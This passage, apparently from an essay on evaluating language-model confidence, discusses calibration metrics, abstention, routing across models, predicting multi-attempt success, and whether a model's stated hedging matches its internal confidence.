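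These results are compatible with a single source of information about correctness that training connects to the model's words, but they don't show that the connection existed before training. The single-confidence view is reduced to the claim that the methods share some information, which isn't enough to establish a true ranking of the models by calibration.

### Choosing a ranking by its use

A person reading a chatbot's reply has one answer to judge and sees only the words. The relevant ranking therefore compares the confidence models state in each answer, or their hedging if the product shows no number, under the product's own prompt. The level of confidence matters here, so ECE and the Brier score are suitable measures. The ranking is the same even if the number reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, because users will take it as the chance that the answer is right.

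For a system that withholds doubtful answers, the order of the scores matters more, since the developer can set a threshold using labelled examples. AUROC for correctness is the natural measure, applied to whatever scores the system can obtain. Token confidence would have been the better choice for all four models in the abstention study. If the model itself decides when to abstain, evaluators should measure the decisions directly. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions when it had the option, but accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. (The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option.)

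Routing, which means sending each question to the most suitable of several models, requires question-level confidence. Yang and colleagues point out that waiting for a cheap model's full answer uses the time and computation that routing is meant to save. The scores must also be comparable across models. Suppose model A's stated confidence is 95% on every question and it is right 70% of the time, while model B's is 80% on every question and it is right 80% of the time. A router that picks the model with the higher confidence will always choose A, the less accurate model. Recalibrating each model separately would fix this, but a constant score still couldn't show which questions suit which model.

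Yang and colleagues tested a related use, predicting whether at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed. If each attempt independently has a chance $\mu$ of being right, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, which for $\mu = 0.7$ is 0.7 after one attempt and 0.973 after three. The prediction therefore depends on $\mu$, not on whether one particular answer is right. For Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, with 64 attempts, predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right were less accurate than those from an ordinary probe with question-level training, with mean squared errors of 0.080 and 0.015 respectively.

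*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for the match between how decisive a model sounds and its internal confidence. Checking this match requires a separate method for measuring each, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct. A model that is internally 90% confident, says so, and is right 60% of the time is faithful but badly calibrated. According to *MetaFaith* (2025), models given no special instructions scored about 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that decisiveness is unrelated to confidence. Asking them to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the wording that worked best differed from model to model.

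An evaluator also has to use some elicitation method to estimate "internal" confidence, so an apparent gap may come from that estimate. Even a real gap need not mean that the model is hiding something. Under Kumaran's account, stated confidence would differ from token confidence because stated confidence expresses readiness to commit. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models to describe themselves, including their uncertainty, in ways that match their behaviour. If that worked, the elicitation methods would agree more often and rankings would reverse less, but the agreement would result from the training and could differ between developers.
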